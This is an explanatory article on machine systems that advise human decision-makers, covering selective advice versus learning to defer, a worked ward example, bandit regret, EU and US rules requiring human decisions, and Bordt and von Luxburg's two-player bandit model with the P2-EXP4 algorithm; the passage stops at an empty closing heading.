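# Learning to advise: machine advice when only a person may decide

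## Four ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine

Computer programs that learn patterns from past cases now advise people who make decisions about other people. A judge in the United States may read a machine's risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A hospital system may alert a doctor that a patient is likely to go into cardiac arrest, and software that grades photographs of the eye may give a clinician a score for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) starts from these three examples. All three are advice-only settings, in which the machine may inform or recommend but a person makes every decision. The person usually also has private information, meaning facts about the case that the machine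 lacks, such as a family history missing from the record.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) defines "learning to advise" as the task of building a machine that advises a human who makes the final decision in every case. The machine may advise in all cases or only in some. People often confuse the requirement that a person always decides with a requirement that the person always sees the machine's output. A hospital can leave every decision to its doctors and still show them the output for only half the patients, so a legal duty to keep a person in charge need not determine what that person sees.

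### Who decides, and who sees what

Those two questions separate four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Always-shown advice | The person, in every case | Every case, always with the machine's output |
| Selective advice | The person, in every case | Every case, with the machine's output only in some |
| Learning to defer | The machine in some cases, the person in the rest | Only the cases that the machine hands over |
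| Full automation | The machine, in every case | Nothing, unless someone reviews the results later |

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes always-shown advice as the current practice, both in real applications and in earlier experiments. It proposes selective advice instead, where the person first makes an unaided estimate and the system then shows its own assessment only if that is likely to improve on the estimate.

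Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. For each case, their model outputs either a prediction, which becomes the decision, or PASS, which leaves the decision to an outside decision-maker. They train the model on the results of the whole system, including the decision-maker, so it doesn't need to be accurate on cases it passes. If the model never passes, the system is fully automated.

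Selective advice and learning to defer are easy to confuse because both leave the doctor to decide some cases unaided. They differ in how they handle the rest. Under selective advice, the doctor examines the patient, reads the machine's output and may override it. Under learning to defer, the machine decides and the doctor never sees the case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) write in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* that learning to defer allocates authority over the decision, whereas selective disclosure of the machine's output allocates information. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had already distinguished models that serve as a tool for a human decider from models that make the final prediction on a chosen subset of cases.

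The word "defer" adds to the confusion because papers use it in three ways. When Madras and colleagues write that a model defers, they mean that it hands the case to a person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the label DEFER for two different things when it compares earlier systems. It lists the options in learning to defer as DEFER and MODEL, and the options in Noti and Chen's system as DEFER and SHOW. In the second pair, DEFER means only that the person, who was going to decide in any case, gets no advice. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), the human defers, by adopting the machine's answer. So a reader who sees "the system deferred in 40% of cases" can't tell who decided the other 60%. "Withholding" is a safer word for showing nothing while the person decides,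 and "deferring" can then keep its original meaning of handing a case over.

### An invented ward with 1,000 cases

The choice between these arrangements can matter more than the quality of the machine. In an invented example, a ward has 1,000 patients, and each needs one decision that later turns out right or wrong. Half the patients are typical and half are atypical. The doctor alone is right in 85% of each group. The machine is right in 95% of the typical cases but only 65% of the atypical ones, perhaps because its training data contained few patients like them. When the doctor sees the machine's advice, she follows it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise keeps to her own judgement. This 80% is called her adherence.

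The doctor alone gets 425 of the 500 typical cases and 425 of the 500 atypical cases right, 850 in all. The machine alone gets 475 typical and 325 atypical cases right, 800 in all.

With always-shown advice, the final decision is the machine's answer with probability 0.8 and the doctor's own with probability 0.2:

- typical cases: 0.8 × 475 + 0.2 × 425 = 380 + 85 = 465
- atypical cases: 0.8 × 325 + 0.2 × 425 = 260 + 85 = 345

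The total is 810. (Wolczynski and colleagues use the same mixture in their training objective, multiplying the machine's loss by the probability that the person accepts its recommendation and the person's own loss by the probability that she rejects it.) If the doctor sees advice only on typical cases, she gets 465 of those right and her usual 425 of the rest, for a total of 890. If the machine decides the typical cases itself, it gets 475 of those right and the doctor still gets 425 of the rest, for a total of 900.

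| Arrangement | Typical (of 500) | Atypical (of 500) | Correct (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 425 | 425 | 850 |
| Machine alone (full automation) | 475 | 325 | 800 |
| Always-shown advice | 465 | 345 | 810 |
| Selective advice, typical cases only | 465 | 425 | 890 |
| Machine decides the typical cases | 475 | 425 | 900 |

Always showing the advice results in 40 fewer correct decisions on the ward than having no machine, because the advice gains 40 among the typical patients and loses 80 among the atypical ones. Hiding it for the atypical patients avoids that loss and results in 40 more correct decisions than having no machine. The doctor and the machine together then do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. The program's own accuracy is 80% in both cases, so the difference comes from when the doctor sees its advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024)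 argues that an adviser's worth lies in what it adds to the expert's decisions after subtracting the burden of advising, and that performing well alone is a different goal.

Constant advice also does harm outside invented wards. Giacchetta and colleagues report that people classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent were right about 79% of the time unaided and about 76% when a model's prediction accompanied every email. That is a small gap on one task, and on their image task the advice helped.

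Several assumptions produce the order in the table, and some of them are fragile.

The most obvious is adherence, the probability $p$ that the doctor follows the advice. Always-shown advice yields $850 - 50p$ correct decisions and selective advice yields $850 + 50p$, so in this ward greater adherence makes always-shown advice worse and selective advice better. At $p = 1$, always-shown advice gives the same 800 as full automation, and selective advice gives the same 900 as letting the machine decide the typical cases. This agrees with a remark by Bhatt and colleagues that handing a case to a model is equivalent to showing the model's answer to someone who always adopts it. Keeping the doctor in charge therefore results in ten fewer correct decisions, 890 instead of 900, all because she overrides the advice on some typical patients, where her judgement is weaker than the machine's.

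The example also assumes that somebody can tell typical patients from atypical ones beforehand. Suppose the sorting misclassifies one in ten patients from each group, and that these patients are otherwise like the rest of their group. Selective advice then yields 878 and letting the machine decide yields 885. If the sorting misclassifies one in three, both yield 850, which is no better than without the machine.

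The harshest assumption is that the doctor follows wrong advice as readily as right advice. If she still follows right advice 80% of the time but wrong advice only 25% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the machine's within each group, always-shown advice yields about 904 correct decisions, selective advice about 902, and the machine deciding the typical cases still 900. This reverses the order, though by tiny margins, because even among atypical patients there are about 49 whom the machine gets right and the doctor gets wrong, and she can benefit from the advice only if she sees it. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether people can recognise bad advice. Noti and Chen, reviewing earlier experiments, conclude that people are poor at judging algorithmic predictions and at choosing when to override them. That makes the first assumption a better guess than the second,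 though it is surely too pessimistic to assume that the doctor can't tell good advice from bad at all.

The arithmetic also counts every error as equally bad. It leaves out the time and effort a doctor spends reconciling her view with advice that contradicts it, which Wolczynski and colleagues stress. It holds her unaided accuracy fixed, but in practice she might take a blank screen as a sign that the patient is unusual and look harder.

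### Online learning on the same ward

So far the accuracies and the adherence were given, but on a real ward nobody knows them in advance. The staff could estimate them from old records before switching the system on. Alternatively, the system could use online learning, revising its rule after each patient while it works.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a doctor choosing treatments as its running example, with the doctor in the role of the algorithm. In each round, the learner observes a patient's history and vital signs (the context), chooses a treatment (the decision) and then observes an outcome, scored as a number (the reward). The learner sees only the effect of the treatment it chose, so its choices determine what data it will have. This is not true of a program that learns from a finished dataset.

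The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner picks from a fixed set of options, each with an unknown average reward. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees information about the case before it picks. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives the example of clinical trials, where the context is the patient's medical record.

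Bandits are hard because the learner has to balance two aims, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe as staying with the option that has given the best rewards so far and exploring others that might give more later. Exploration means choosing an option that may be worse in order to learn its value. To see why a learner cannot skip it, suppose (invented numbers again) that a standard drug helps 60% of patients and a new one helps 70%, and that the ward tries each drug once. With probability 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, the standard drug works and the new one fails. A program that always prescribes the drug with the better success rate so far will then never prescribe the new one again, because the new drug's recorded rate stays at zero and the standard drug's can never fall to zero. Over 1,000 patients, this leads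 to about 100 fewer recoveries than prescribing the new drug would.

Those 100 recoveries are the program's regret: the total reward lost, over all rounds, compared with the best fixed rule in a stated class. If $V(\pi^*)$ is the average reward per round of the best rule in the class and $y_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = T \, V(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\Big].$$

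Low regret means that the learner did nearly as well as the best rule in a stated class, but the class may leave out better rules. Suppose a system whose options are forms of support for the doctor, as in the contextual bandit of Bhatt and colleagues, shows its advice in all 1,000 of the earlier cases, and the doctor gets 810 right. If the class holds only the rules "always show" and "never show", the regret is 40. Adding the rule "show on typical cases only" raises the regret to 80, although the doctor still gets 810 cases right. A system with no regret against this larger class would get 890 right, ten fewer than the 900 reached when the machine decides the typical cases itself, because the class doesn't include that option.

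Researchers look for algorithms whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, typically in proportion to its square root. If the number of patients then grows a hundredfold, total regret grows only tenfold, so the average regret per patient falls to a tenth of what it was.

How fast a system can learn also depends on what it finds out after each decision. Under bandit feedback, it observes only the result of the chosen option, as with the two drugs. Full feedback lets it work out what every option would have yielded. For example, if the ward's decision is a diagnosis and a laboratory confirms the correct answer a week later, the staff can score the doctor's diagnosis, the machine's, and any other, so no patient has to receive a doubtful diagnosis just to help the system learn.

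*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) covers the two kinds of feedback in separate chapters and includes a reduction from bandit feedback to full feedback. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives a very simple version. With a small probability, the algorithm picks an option uniformly at random and uses the result to estimate the losses of all the options. In the remaining rounds, it passes these estimates to a full-feedback method as if they were real observations. With four treatments and a random choice for one patient in ten, each treatment is chosen at random for one patient in forty, so each such result has to count forty times to make up for the rounds without one. The estimates are right on average but very noisy, and a tenth of the patients get a random treatment. Bordt and von Luxburg call direct exploration "highly problematic" in medicine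 and note that it is often possible only during development, such as in a controlled study of how doctors respond to different kinds of recommendation.

Advice falls between the two kinds of feedback. The laboratory result shows whether the machine's answer was right, but once a doctor has seen the advice, there is no record of what she would have decided without it. Noti and Chen's procedure supplies that record, because the person commits to an estimate before any advice appears, but it cannot show how she would have reacted to advice that the system withheld. Giacchetta and colleagues handle the problem by giving each case to at least two people, one with the machine's output and one without. This is feasible for emails but much less so for patients in a ward. Withholding advice at random is milder than treating patients at random, because the doctor still decides, but withholding a correct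 alert can also do harm.

Learning to advise is harder than learning to act because the machine can only make a recommendation, and the doctor decides what to do with it. The machine therefore has to learn how the doctor responds to its advice as well as which decisions are good for the patient. The same recommendation can lead to different treatments for two patients who look identical in the machine's data, because the doctor may know things about them that are not in the data.

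## When a person is required to decide

The doctor on the invented ward made every decision because that was a condition of the example. In real hospitals, insurance companies and clinics, the requirement comes partly from law. Some laws require that a person decide, while others require only that a person be able to override the machine, or that the software show the person its output or the reasons for it.

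In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by automated processing alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, interprets Article 22 in a dispute about credit scores. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which advisory software falls outside that regulation. At the state level, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) deals with insurers who refuse to pay for care, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* deals with psychotherapy.

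| Rule | Must a person decide? | Must a person be able to override? | Must a person see the output or its basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No general duty | Yes, for high-risk systems | Overseers must be able to interpret the output, but not necessarily in every case |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes by default, for decisions with serious effects | Yes, on request, where an exception permits automation | The person affected may learn the logic; no duty towards the decider |
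| FDA guidance | No | Only if the maker wants the software to stay unregulated | The basis of the recommendations presented, on the same condition |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, at least for denials, delays and modifications | Follows from the duty to decide | No, but the clinician must review the patient's case |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes, for therapeutic decisions | Follows from the duty to approve | Yes, for recommendations and treatment plans |

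None of the five rules expressly forbids withholding advice, but other law might still punish it. For example, a hospital could face a negligence claim if its software detected a bleed and hid the warning.

### Decisions reserved for people

California's law covers utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether the care a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Insurers may use software in the review, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A health plan that willfully breaks these rules commits a crime. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) places the law alongside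 recent federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans within the public insurance program for older Americans.

The rule restricts approvals less than denials, probably on purpose. The list of forbidden acts leaves out approving, and the statute lets a plan's ordinary staff approve requests while only clinicians may deny or modify them. An insurer could therefore argue that software may approve requests by itself and pass the rest to a clinician, which would be a form of learning to defer. Taken literally, the sentence that reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians contradicts this argument, but it refers back to the clause on denials and modifications. Either way, the clinician must review the patient's case. The statute doesn't require the insurer to show her the software's conclusion, and hiding it might make her review more independent.

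Illinois's therapy law took effect on August 1, 2025. It bars licensed therapists from letting artificial intelligence make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations or treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Therapists may also use AI for record-keeping and similar support if they keep full responsibility for its outputs. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

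Of the five rules, only this one might forbid withholding advice if taken literally. If a selective system drafts a treatment plan, predicts that the therapist would do better without it, and hides it, the system has generated a plan that nobody reviewed. The literal reading seems strained, because the Act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, and a plan that nobody sees can't reach a client. A cautious developer could avoid the question by having the system decide whether to advise before it drafts anything.

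Article 22 of the GDPR reaches much further than either state law. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes the right. Automated decisions are allowed where they are necessary for a contract, where a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Even then she can obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the result. A decision that falls under one of these exceptions may still be based on health data only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it. A European hospital that wanted a machine to decide treatment by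 itself would probably need such consent or such a law.

The GDPR requires disclosure to the person affected by a decision. If the decision is automated, she may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 does not specify what a human decider must see, and if the doctor decides without advice from the machine, the decision is not automated at all.

### Overriding the machine and checking its grounds

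Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design, though people often cite it as a rule that humans must make the decisions. The maker of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two people must confirm it, with some exceptions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, traces the idea of oversight to the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, where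 its purpose is to prevent harm from misuse, intentional or not, rather than to decide each case.

Article 14 also does not oblige a hospital to show the treating doctor every output. The overseer may be someone else. A hospital might satisfy the provision by having a senior clinician who can inspect the withheld outputs and switch the system off, even if the treating doctor sees advice for only half her patients. A system whose withheld outputs nobody can inspect would be much harder to defend, because nobody could discover that it had withheld advice it should have given.

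These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone them. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

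It is uncertain whether Article 14 will ever apply directly to medical devices. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Council of member states succeeded in keeping the AI Act's requirements alongside those of device law during negotiations over the amendment. But the European Commission has also proposed revising device law, and the law firm Osborne Clarke explains that this would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to AI-enabled devices. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects that revision to become the main forum for settling how the two sets of rules fit together.

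The American guidance concerns which software the FDA regulates, and leaves open who must make a medical decision. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, advisory software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines.
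- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these comes under the FDA's oversight as a device. That doesn't ban it, and regulators have authorised a few devices that work without a clinician's judgement. The guidance is nonbinding, so a maker may satisfy the statute in another way.

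*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) describes the FDA guidance of January 6, 2026, which replaced the 2022 version. The FDA issued a slightly corrected text on January 29. Under the guidance, software that gives a specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

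This leniency does not extend to urgent decisions. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for it, but a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry has no time to check the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. This is plausible, but the guidance cites only one conference paper, from 2004, for the claim about urgency.

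The fourth criterion applies only to recommendations that the software presents, so staying silent about a patient doesn't by itself breach it. Silence does create a risk that the guidance recognises, because the FDA counts failing to act when no prompt appears as one of the two errors that automation bias can cause. A doctor who is used to warnings may take silence as reassurance. The guidance recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, and tell the professional about missing or unexpected data. A maker of selective software who followed this in good faith would presumably also explain when and why the program stays silent.

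### When the human decision is only nominal

Suppose a doctor approves every recommendation within seconds, so that she has formally decided each case. That would probably not be enough in California, where the reviewer has to consider the patient's circumstances, or in Illinois, where the therapist has to review a plan as well as approve it. The FDA guidance would not address her behavior, because the fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to enable. Article 14 requires makers to enable overseers to notice their own automation bias, but it can't make overseers resist that bias.

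Agreement with the machine is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, though. In the ward of 1,000 patients, if each decision has two possible answers and the doctor's errors are independent of the machine's within each group, she would agree with the machine in 710 cases without seeing its advice. If she always sees the advice and follows it in 80% of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, her final decision matches the machine's in 942 cases. The advice changed her decision in 232 of those, 96 for the better and 136 for the worse, and she overrode it in the remaining 58 cases. An auditor who had only the log could not tell these 232 cases from the 710 where she would have agreed anyway, and might conclude that she approves almost everything without thinking.

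The auditor needs evidence of what the person deciding would have chosen without the advice to tell these cases apart. A law that required the machine's output to be on the screen from the start of every case would therefore make it harder to check that the person really made the decision.

A score can also determine the outcome when someone else formally makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Given that finding, the Court of Justice of the European Union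 held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played "a determining role" in the granting of credit. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by calling the score preparatory, and the lender could not have explained the calculation because it didn't know how it was done.

On the invented ward, too, advice that the doctor always follows amounts to full automation. But the Court didn't say how much adherence is too much. It assumed that lenders draw strongly on the score, and the factual finding concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still think hard about everyone else. If doctors followed "do not admit" almost without exception, the same argument could apply to the patients they turned away, even if their overall adherence was moderate. It is less clear whether the judgment extends to a hospital that runs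 its own software, because the reasoning depended partly on one company producing the score and another making the decision.

Software that only sets the order of a queue can still affect outcomes, even though a person decides every case. Suppose thirty scans are waiting for one radiologist, who needs ten minutes for each. The patient at the back waits 290 minutes. If he is having a stroke, his place in the queue may matter more than anything the radiologist later concludes. Nobody reviews the order set by the software unless she can see and change it.

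California's ban on delay could apply to an insurer's program that moves requests down the queue because they look unnecessary, even if a clinician eventually rules on each. Under the GDPR, much would depend on whether the wait affected the patient significantly, which is easy to argue for a suspected stroke but hard for a routine eye photograph. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. In a similar case, the FDA guidance treats software that takes a radiologist's findings and indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre as a device, because its output is specific and time-critical.

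The order of a queue also conveys advice. A radiologist who knows that the program puts the most dangerous scans first learns something from a scan's position, even if she never sees a score. A hospital that wants her unaided reading therefore has to hide the ranking too.

### Why reserve the decision for a person

One reason to require a person to decide is accountability. A California insurer that refuses a request must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, and Illinois leaves therapists fully responsible for what their software produces. But if the reviewer has no time to check the software and no means of finding its errors, naming the reviewer gives the company someone to blame without helping the patient. Compensation doesn't require a human decision, because a court could hold a hospital or a manufacturer liable for what a machine did.

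The best reply is that paying for a mistake is different from explaining a decision and correcting it. A company can pay, but the patient's doctor also needs someone who has considered this case, can say why the answer was no, and has the authority to change it. This doesn't justify approving decisions in seconds, since a reviewer who never looked at the case can't explain much. If the system hides a warning, a doctor can't fairly be held responsible for ignoring it, so the responsibility has to fall on whoever approved the rule for showing advice.

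The patient's claim to a human judgement doesn't depend on whether people decide better than machines. The GDPR's safeguards are largely about how an institution treats someone. They let her reach a human being, put her side and contest the outcome. Requiring a person to decide can lead to more wrong decisions. On the invented ward it led to ten more, and those ten patients might well have preferred the machine.

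The GDPR partly addresses this by letting people waive the protection by explicit consent. The California and Illinois laws allow no such waiver for the decisions they reserve for a person. Allowing a waiver fits the idea of a claim better, because a patient can choose not to press a claim that belongs to her. Her consent means little, though, if the alternative is a six-month wait. The claim also seems stronger for some decisions than for others. Someone refused an operation may have a lot to say about it, while a patient whose retinal photograph is being graded has almost nothing to add. A doctor who decides without seeing the machine's output satisfies the claim at least as well as one who sees it.

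A third reason to require a person to decide is that the machine lacks some of the facts. The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) quotes State Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1120, as saying that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs". Unlike the other two reasons, this is an empirical claim that evidence can refute. A person who knows more does not always decide better. On the ward, under the same assumptions as before, the doctor is right in 75% of her disagreements with the machine about atypical patients, but the machine is right in 77% of their disagreements about typical ones.

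Becker's argument also fits a treating doctor better than the insurer's reviewer his law covers. The reviewer may never meet the patient. The statute requires the software to use the patient's history, the circumstances the requesting doctor describes and other relevant information in the record, which is close to what the human reviewer has to consider. If both work from the same file, the reviewer has no private information to contribute.

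But she can still phone the doctor and ask, and a treating doctor can do more. She may notice that the patient seems confused about her tablets, ask a question that isn't on any form, and learn that the patient stopped taking them a month ago. A hospital could try to record every such fact for the machine, but nobody can list them all beforehand, and entering them takes time that the advice was supposed to save. This is a good argument for letting the person depart from the advice in any given case, but not for making her decide cases where she knows nothing that the machine doesn't. The argument also weakens as records improve.

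## A bandit model with two players: the machine recommends, the person acts

When a doctor rejects a machine's advice because she knows the patient has stopped taking their tablets, the machine observes only what the doctor did and, later, how the patient fared. These observations don't show whether the advice was poor or the doctor knew more. Bordt and von Luxburg presented a mathematical model of this problem in 2022 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. They treat advice as a cooperative game between two players and prove how much reward the players may lose while learning to work together.

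### One round of the game

Player 1 is the machine and Player 2 is the person. The game lasts $T$ rounds, and each round has five steps:

1. The machine observes its context $x_t$, for example the patient's electronic record.
2. The machine chooses a recommendation $r_t$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible recommendations.
3. The person observes this recommendation and her own context $z_t$, for example what she has learned at the bedside.
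4. The person chooses an action $a_t$ from $K$ possible actions, such as treating or waiting.
5. Both players observe the action and a reward $y_t$ between 0 and 1.

The model represents private information by giving the machine and the person separate contexts, so each can have information the other lacks. A machine may have a patient's genome, which no doctor could review in full. Even when both receive the same image, the machine may detect fine patterns that people can't perceive.

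A recommendation can be a suggested action, a confidence range, an image with some regions highlighted, or almost anything else. If the possible recommendations include a blank screen, the model covers machines that advise only in some cases as well as those that always advise. The reward depends on the patient and the action, so a recommendation can affect it only by influencing which action the person takes.

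Each player has a finite set of policies, or fixed decision rules. The machine has $N_1$ policies, which can be pictured as different computer programs, and each policy $f$ turns the record $x$ into a recommendation $f(x)$. The person has $N_2$ policies, which amount to different ways of reading the advice. Each policy $g$ turns the recommendation and her own context $z$ into an action $g(f(x), z)$. The average reward of a pair of policies is $Y(g,f)$. Regret has the same formula as before, where the best rule is now the pair with the highest $Y(g,f)$.

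The best program for a doctor who obeys every alarm may be a bad one for a doctor who ignores the first two, so the players are measured against the best combination of a program and a way of reading it. The theorems concern minimax regret, the regret of the best possible learning algorithms on their worst-case problem.

In this model, "opacity" means exactly that each player has access only to its own set of policies. The machine has no information about what the doctor would have done with a different recommendation, and the doctor doesn't know what the other programs would have recommended. People usually call a neural network opaque because nobody understands how it works, but it would not count as opaque here if the doctor could run it, and every alternative to it, on the patient's data. The doctor is still opaque to even a simple program if it has no access to her habits.

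### What the missing knowledge costs

Suppose first that there is no private information and no opacity, so that both players see the same context and know both sets of policies. The doctor could then ignore the recommendations and act as a single learner choosing among all $N_1N_2$ pairs. A standard algorithm for this task, EXP4, keeps a weight on every pair, picks actions according to the weights and adjusts the weights after each result. Its expected regret is at most

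$$\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}.$$

With 10,000 patients, two actions and 100 policies on each side, this comes to about 607. The number of pairs appears only inside a logarithm because one result gives information about many pairs. If the doctor treats a patient and the treatment fails, that counts against every pair that would have treated that patient, which might be 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs.

At the other extreme, the players could test the pairs one at a time, as if each were a slot machine. This works even with private information and opacity, because both players see all past rewards and can agree beforehand on a rule for choosing each player's next policy from those rewards. But the regret bound is then of order $\sqrt{TN_1N_2}$, which is 10,000 in the example before multiplying by the constant of 25 in the proof. This bound is uninformative because regret over the example's 10,000 rounds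 cannot exceed 10,000.

Bordt and von Luxburg then ask whether better coordination could bring both numbers of policies back inside the logarithm. Their lower bound rules this out for the machine's policies. With either private information or opacity alone, there are problems on which the regret is at least

$$c\sqrt{TN_1}$$

for some fixed constant $c > 0$. This holds even if there are only two actions and the person follows a single rule that never changes.

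The proof uses a problem in which the machine learns about only one of 100 programs from each result. The machine can point the doctor to any of 100 items on a sheet that only she can see. Program 1 always points to item 1, program 2 to item 2, and so on. The doctor treats if the item is marked and waits otherwise. Treating always succeeds and waiting always fails. The reward for pointing to item 7 therefore depends only on whether item 7 is marked on that day's sheet, and the machine learns nothing about the other marks. Each program is like one arm of a slot machine. Having only two actions doesn't help, because the machine can't work out which other recommendations would also have led the doctor to treat.

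To isolate the effect of opacity, the proof lets both players read the same chart. The doctor converts the chart into marks by a private rule, and there are so many possible charts that the same one almost never comes up twice. The machine therefore can't predict her, even though it has all of her data. Better records could remove the doctor's private information by capturing every fact she knows, but the machine would still have to learn how she uses those facts. That is easier with real doctors, who tend to treat similar patients alike, than with the proof's worst-case doctor, whose reaction to a new chart can't be predicted from earlier ones.

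An obvious objection is that the doctor should learn to treat everyone, since treating always works. Bordt and von Luxburg anticipate this and propose shuffling, in every round, which action is rewarded and which program gives which recommendation, so that she could not do better by abandoning her rule. They write that they are "convinced" the lower bound still holds after this change, but they sketch the argument without a full proof.

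### P2-EXP4: the person chooses the program

The lower bound leaves room for a method whose regret grows with the square root of $N_1$ and only slowly with $N_2$. Their algorithm P2-EXP4 (the name refers to Player 2) achieves this by letting the person tell the machine which program to run. She keeps a table of weights $Q_{ij}$, one for each combination of program $i$ and way of reading $j$. The weights start equal and add up to 1. Each round then goes as follows:

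1. She draws a program at random, with the probability $q_i$ that its row of the table adds up to, and tells the machine to run it.
2. The machine gives that program's recommendation.
3. She checks which action each of her ways of reading suggests, and draws an action using the weights in that program's row. Let $p_k$ be the probability of action $k$ at this step.
4. She observes the reward $y$ and computes an estimate for every action. For the action she took, it is $1 - (1-y)/(q_i p_k)$. For every other action it is 1.
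5. She gives each way of reading, combined with the program that ran, the estimate of the action it suggested. Every pair with a different program gets 1.
6. She multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{estimate}}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate, and rescales the table so that it adds up to 1 again.

Suppose there are two programs, A and B, and the doctor either follows the advice or relies on her own judgement, so each of the four pairs starts with a weight of 25%. She draws program A, which recommends treatment, while her own judgement is to wait. She then draws "treat", and the treatment fails. The estimate for treating is $1 - 1/(0.5 \times 0.5) = -3$, so the pair "program A, follow it" gets $-3$ and the other three get 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight of the failed pair drops to about 18% and the others rise to about 27% each. If the treatment had succeeded, every estimate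 would have been 1 and the weights would not have changed.

The estimate of $-3$ is below the lowest possible reward, 0, because it makes up for how rarely the doctor tests this pair's choice. She had a one in four chance of drawing both program A and treatment, which gives $-3$, and a three in four chance of recording a 1. The average, weighted by these chances, is 0, which is the pair's true result for this patient.

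The case also shows how opacity limits what the doctor learns from a failure. Program B might have recommended treatment too, in which case following B would also have failed. The doctor doesn't know what B recommended, so she doesn't penalize B. If B did recommend treatment and she had known it, this one failure would have lowered the weights of two pairs.

To prove the regret bound, Bordt and von Luxburg treat "treat after hearing from program A" and "treat after hearing from program B" as different actions. P2-EXP4 then makes exactly the same moves as EXP4 on a larger problem with $KN_1$ actions, and the known bound for EXP4 becomes

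$$\sqrt{2TKN_1\ln(N_1N_2)}.$$

In the running example the bound is about 6,070, ten times the 607 for players who know everything, because $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Additional programs raise the bound much more than additional ways of reading them. Giving the doctor 200 ways of reading raises it to about 6,290, whereas giving the machine 200 programs raises it to about 8,900.

### When learning is easy

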